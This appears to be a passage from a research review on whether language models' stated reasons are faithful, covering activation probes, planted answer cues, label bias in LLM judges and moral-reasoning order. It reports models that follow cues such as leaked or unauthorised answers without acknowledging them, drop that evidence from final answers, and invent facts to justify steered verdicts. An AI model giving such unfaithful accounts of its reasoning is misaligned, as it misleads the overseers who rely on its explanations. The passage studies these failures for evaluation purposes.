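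AUC measures the probe's success. It is the probability that the probe correctly ranks a text the model ends up calling acceptable against one it ends up calling unacceptable, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares this task with a logic task, giving accuracy in percent for direct and reasoned answers.

| Model | Acceptability, direct → reasoned | AUC | Logic, direct → reasoned | AUC |
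|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 → 81.2 | 0.996 | 62.4 → 62.2 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.8 → 88.6 | 0.996 | 65.4 → 89.6 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 85.8 → 85.4 | 0.993 | 64.2 → 67.6 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.0 → 86.6 | 0.998 | 72.4 → 83.2 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.0 → 86.4 | 0.998 | 78.4 → 88.6 | 0.778 |

On acceptability, the probe predicted the verdicts almost perfectly, and reasoning hardly changed accuracy. The probe must also have predicted the model's mistakes, because the largest Qwen model gave the correct label 86.4% of the time, and a probe that tracked only the correct label would have scored roughly 0.86.

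Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of any model's acceptability verdicts. On another task, spotting anachronisms, reasoning brought little benefit overall, but every model changed more than half its answers when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a chain containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Both tests used only answers that were initially correct, and wrong answers may be less stable.

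The researchers also pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, which flipped more answers than pushing in a random direction. Some models then invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) similarly distinguishes rationalising a predetermined answer from losing the connection between the steps and the answer. A weakness of the experiment is that the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself.

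The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues had some success predicting one reasoning model's answers but little success changing them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether reasoning models would call an outside tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Altering the models' activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. But *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision formed late in its reasoning. It also warns that activations taken after the reasoning may contain what the model has just written, so a match between those activations and the stated reason doesn't show that the reason came before the decision.

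So simple acceptability verdicts seem to be largely settled before a small model starts reasoning. Verdicts on a long quarrel with arguments on both sides may be more like answers in the logic task, and the same probe could test this.

### Causes that the reasons omit

Young planted cues favouring wrong options in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a model switched to the cued option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models.

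| Cue | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, Claude (%) | Acknowledged, second method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained it without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

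By Claude's count, acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict it well. The two methods disagree most about the expert, probably because the keyword search counts any mention as acknowledgement. A model can write "the professor says B", claim to have worked out B independently, and still have based its answer on the professor's.

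Some switches may have had nothing to do with the cue. Young ran each question once without cues, and moving the wrong option to first place produced 186 switches to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also unrelated to the cue, the acknowledged share of the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The 50% figure is a rough upper estimate, since moving an option can have an effect of its own.

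The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the study's design. Young reports 2025 results from Chen, Benton and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young himself measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress it, although a final answer may also be too short to mention much. A platform that saved only the final explanation would usually lose the evidence that a cue had played a part.

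Activations can sometimes reveal a cue's influence when the text does not. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on activations from cases where the reasoning never mentioned the cue. Before any reasoning, the probes predicted which answers would follow the cue about as well as GPT-5 nano did from the complete text. After the reasoning, they did better than GPT-5 nano. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained for this task on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5 nano, a small general-purpose model, was not.

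Similar behaviour can occur without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models and found systematic biases in their answers, along with reasoning that supported those answers. Some models altered the facts in one version of a question but not in another. A researcher could test a moral judge for this by asking it whether the narrator is at fault and, in a separate call, whether the narrator is blameless. If the model answered yes to both and described the facts differently each time, that would suggest the form of the question had helped decide the verdict.

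### Labels shown to a judge

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels influence LLM judges. Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters chose the better of two summaries of a document. In the main experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither should have had a real advantage.

The judges saw the summaries without labels, with "true" labels (one from a language model, one from an older summarising program), with these labels swapped, or with placebo labels that looked credible but carried no information. The "true" labels were accurate only in comparisons that used a summary of each kind. The researchers tried three protocols:

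- **Baseline:** the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation.
- **Structured reasoning:** the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence locking:** the judge first writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scores the summaries from these notes without changing them, and the scores determine the verdict.

Their label-anchoring measure compares the verdicts with and without labels. Let $F$ be the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, $O$ the rise for the other summary and $T$ the rise in ties, with any fall counted as 0. Then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

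$$LAO = \frac{F}{F+O+T}.$$

This measures the direction of the movement, not its size. With evidence locking and true labels, Qwen2.5-7B moved by 0.010 towards the favoured summary and 0.003 towards the other, which gives 0.77, although only about ten verdicts in 1,000 moved towards the label. The raw counts are easier to interpret. These are Gemma-2-9B's verdicts per 1,000, in the order first summary / second summary / tie:

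| Protocol | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 | 960 / 40 / 0 |
| Structured reasoning | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 540 / 220 / 240 |
| Evidence locking | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

With true labels, the anchoring measure across all five judges was 1.00 for the baseline, 0.91 to 1.00 for structured reasoning and 0.00 to 0.77 for evidence locking. With swapped labels, it was about 0 for the baseline, varied widely for structured reasoning and was mostly near 0 for evidence locking. With placebo labels, it was about 1.00 for three judges under the baseline, 0.68 to 1.00 for structured reasoning and at most 0.63 for evidence locking.

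Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts under the first two protocols, but it is less clear that the judges responded to the labels' content. If they had favoured the summary labelled as the language model's, swapping the labels should have reversed their choices. Instead, every baseline judge chose the first summary at least 750 times in 1,000 under both true and swapped labels. A preference for the first summary whenever labels are present would explain this better. Tapwal and colleagues describe the baseline's anchoring under swapped labels as negligible in one passage and strong in another.

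Structured reasoning also wasn't a clean test of reasoning before the verdict, because its printed prompt lists the criteria but puts the verdict before the explanation in the requested output. The judges may therefore have given direct verdicts under longer instructions. They were most easily swayed under this protocol when the researchers padded one summary or made it sound more confident.

Under evidence locking, the judges resisted every cue, mainly because they nearly always declared a tie. That was usually right, since of the 100 pairs that two people checked, one person called 94 ties and the other 92. But a judge that always declared a tie would be just as unaffected by labels, and pairs of equal quality can't show whether judges using this protocol would still recognise a better summary.

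The study reports that when labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations differed from the originals by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is identical, 0.5 is unrelated and 1 is opposite. Two explanations of the same verdict seem unlikely to differ that much, so the figure may measure something else. The researchers treat resistance to cues as necessary for reliable explanations, but not as proof that an explanation is faithful.

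### A model that fills in its verdict first

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, using whatever it has already written on either side. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave one such model, LLaDA-8B, claims to fact-check along with evidence. The model had to return a verdict and a justification of about 48 tokens, in either order. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two left-to-right models.

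| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 89.5 | 88.0 |

LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps and completed the justification afterwards, whichever order the prompt requested. Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had written a set share of the output. Accuracy fell as that share rose, from 86.6% at 25% to 79.2% at 50%, 73.8% at 75% and 71.9% at 90%. The model often had the right verdict early but switched as errors accumulated in its justification.

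The final figure is even weaker because a model that always answered "refuted" would have done about as well. Devasier's separate results for true and false claims in another test imply that about 71% of the claims were false. The accuracy without a delay is also identical to the verdict-first result. If Devasier put the verdict first throughout, the model was justifying a verdict that was still blank earlier in its output, which is an unusual way to reason.

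In another test, Devasier set the verdict to the wrong answer and let the model write a justification around it. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the rest it supported the wrong one, through faulty logic (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or other errors (6%). When the model then had to choose a verdict from these justifications, with the most revealing words masked, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by people. LLaDA therefore settles on a verdict before its reasons, but bad reasons can still change that verdict.

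These results don't carry over directly to left-to-right models. LLaDA can condition on its early verdict while it fills in the justification, even if the justification appears first on the page, so the requested order mostly affects layout. In a left-to-right model, the order determines what the verdict can depend on. If the model reasons first, any early leaning exists only in its activations, and the verdict can draw on the whole chain of thought.

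### Moral reasons before and after a decision

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons models gave when they reasoned before deciding with those they gave when they decided first and then explained. The 640 dilemmas were based on the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving more lives or more years of life, and eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

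| Average over models | Consequentialist minus deontological share | Tendency to save the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the decision | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Reasons after the decision | 0.230 | 0.641 |

The first score runs from −1 to 1 and the second from 0 to 1. Consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the total before a decision and 62% after it. According to the abstract, reasoning before a decision tends to favour deontological principles, but on average the two kinds were almost equal at that stage. Deontological reasons had a clear lead only when the groups differed by gender.

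The decisions changed too, which complicates the comparison. A model that decided first was less likely to save the larger group, so it sometimes had a different decision to justify. A model that saved one doctor instead of five criminals could hardly cite the number of lives, but it could cite the doctor's future contribution. Samway and colleagues suggest that models deciding directly draw on learned associations with the people described, then construct consequentialist justifications. Some of those decisions may also have depended on format, as Oh and Demberg found with similar dilemmas. In those cases, the model would have been explaining a choice that the moral facts had not determined. Comparing only cases where both orders led to the same decision would separate the effect of order from the effect of the decision.

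Across models, the share of a given type of reason also generally correlated more strongly with saving the larger group when the reasons came before the decision than when they came after it. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning given beforehand is more faithful, but acknowledge that a correlation can't establish cause. A chain of thought written to support an early leaning would match the decision just as well.

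Five of six reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons than similar conventional models prompted to reason first. Madur found that thinking mode changed the stated ethical framework more often than the verdict. Both findings are reasons not to treat one stated principle as a model's fixed moral view.

### Plausible arguments for both verdicts

Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, asked eight models to argue both that a post was sexist and that it was not. The posts came from 2,140 social media comments that annotators had labelled implicitly sexist. Human raters assessed 600 pairs of posts and arguments. Depending on the model, they rated 71% to 92% of the arguments condemning a post and 78% to 94% of those defending it as at least somewhat helpful for understanding the view being argued.

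The better detectors usually appealed to different values when condemning the posts than when defending them. For example, GPT-3.5 relied mainly on care and equality to condemn them, while a defence of traditional gender roles might be based on loyalty or purity.

The clearest example is WizardLM, which scored an F1 of 0.53 at classifying posts as sexist or not. The researchers describe this as close to random guessing. Yet raters found 90% of its condemnations and 94% of its defences at least somewhat helpful. A moderator who read a convincing argument from this model would learn almost nothing about whether it could recognise sexism.

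In terms of probability, a plausible reason $R$ supports the idea that a model has a settled view $S$ only if the model is more likely to write it with that view than without it:

$$\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(\text{not }S\mid R)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(R\mid \text{not }S)} .$$

If the model writes an equally good reason in both cases, the last fraction is 1 and the reason adds no evidence. Guo and colleagues used models that are now old, and excluded six of the 14 they first tried because those six did not produce suitable arguments (Claude 2 refused to defend the posts). The prompts also told the models which side to take, so the experiment shows what the selected models could do on request, not that they change sides unprompted.

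### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Limiting the information used for the verdict can make the reasons matter more. For the invoice text, the model could answer in separate calls whether the narrator made a promise, whether the manager asked directly and whether the client's account needed correcting. In a final call, it would judge from those questions and answers alone, much as a summary-only judge works from a summary.

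Young reports that Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) made reasoning more faithful by splitting questions into sub-questions, with faithfulness measured by how well the intermediate steps matched the final answers. That result is three years old, so a platform would need to test the method on its own model. It could reverse the answer to one sub-question, for example by stating that there was no promise, and see whether the verdict changes.

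Separating the stages doesn't guarantee that the written reasons are faithful. If a leaning kept the promise off the list of questions, that leaning will still affect the verdict. Evidence locking has a similar problem, because the judge's leaning can influence which passages it quotes.

### Unfaithful reasons that still help

A moderator may not need to know how the model reached its verdict. If the model writes that a post threatens a named person and quotes the threat, the moderator can check the quotation and the policy. The verdict can be correct even if the model was reacting to a slur elsewhere in the post. Young cites a related argument from Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring a model even when it doesn't exactly reflect the model's internal process.

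Guo and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Raters found it hard to think of defences for the sexist posts, so the models' arguments helped them understand why some people don't regard such posts as sexist. Asking a judge for the best case against its own verdict could likewise alert a moderator to a fact the first explanation left out.

This kind of check works for the reasons the model states, but not for a hidden influence. If an irrelevant label tipped a close case, the explanation may still contain only true and relevant facts. The moderator could approve each decision and miss that similar posts with a different label had received the opposite verdict. To find that pattern, someone would have to run the judge again on the same post with a different label.
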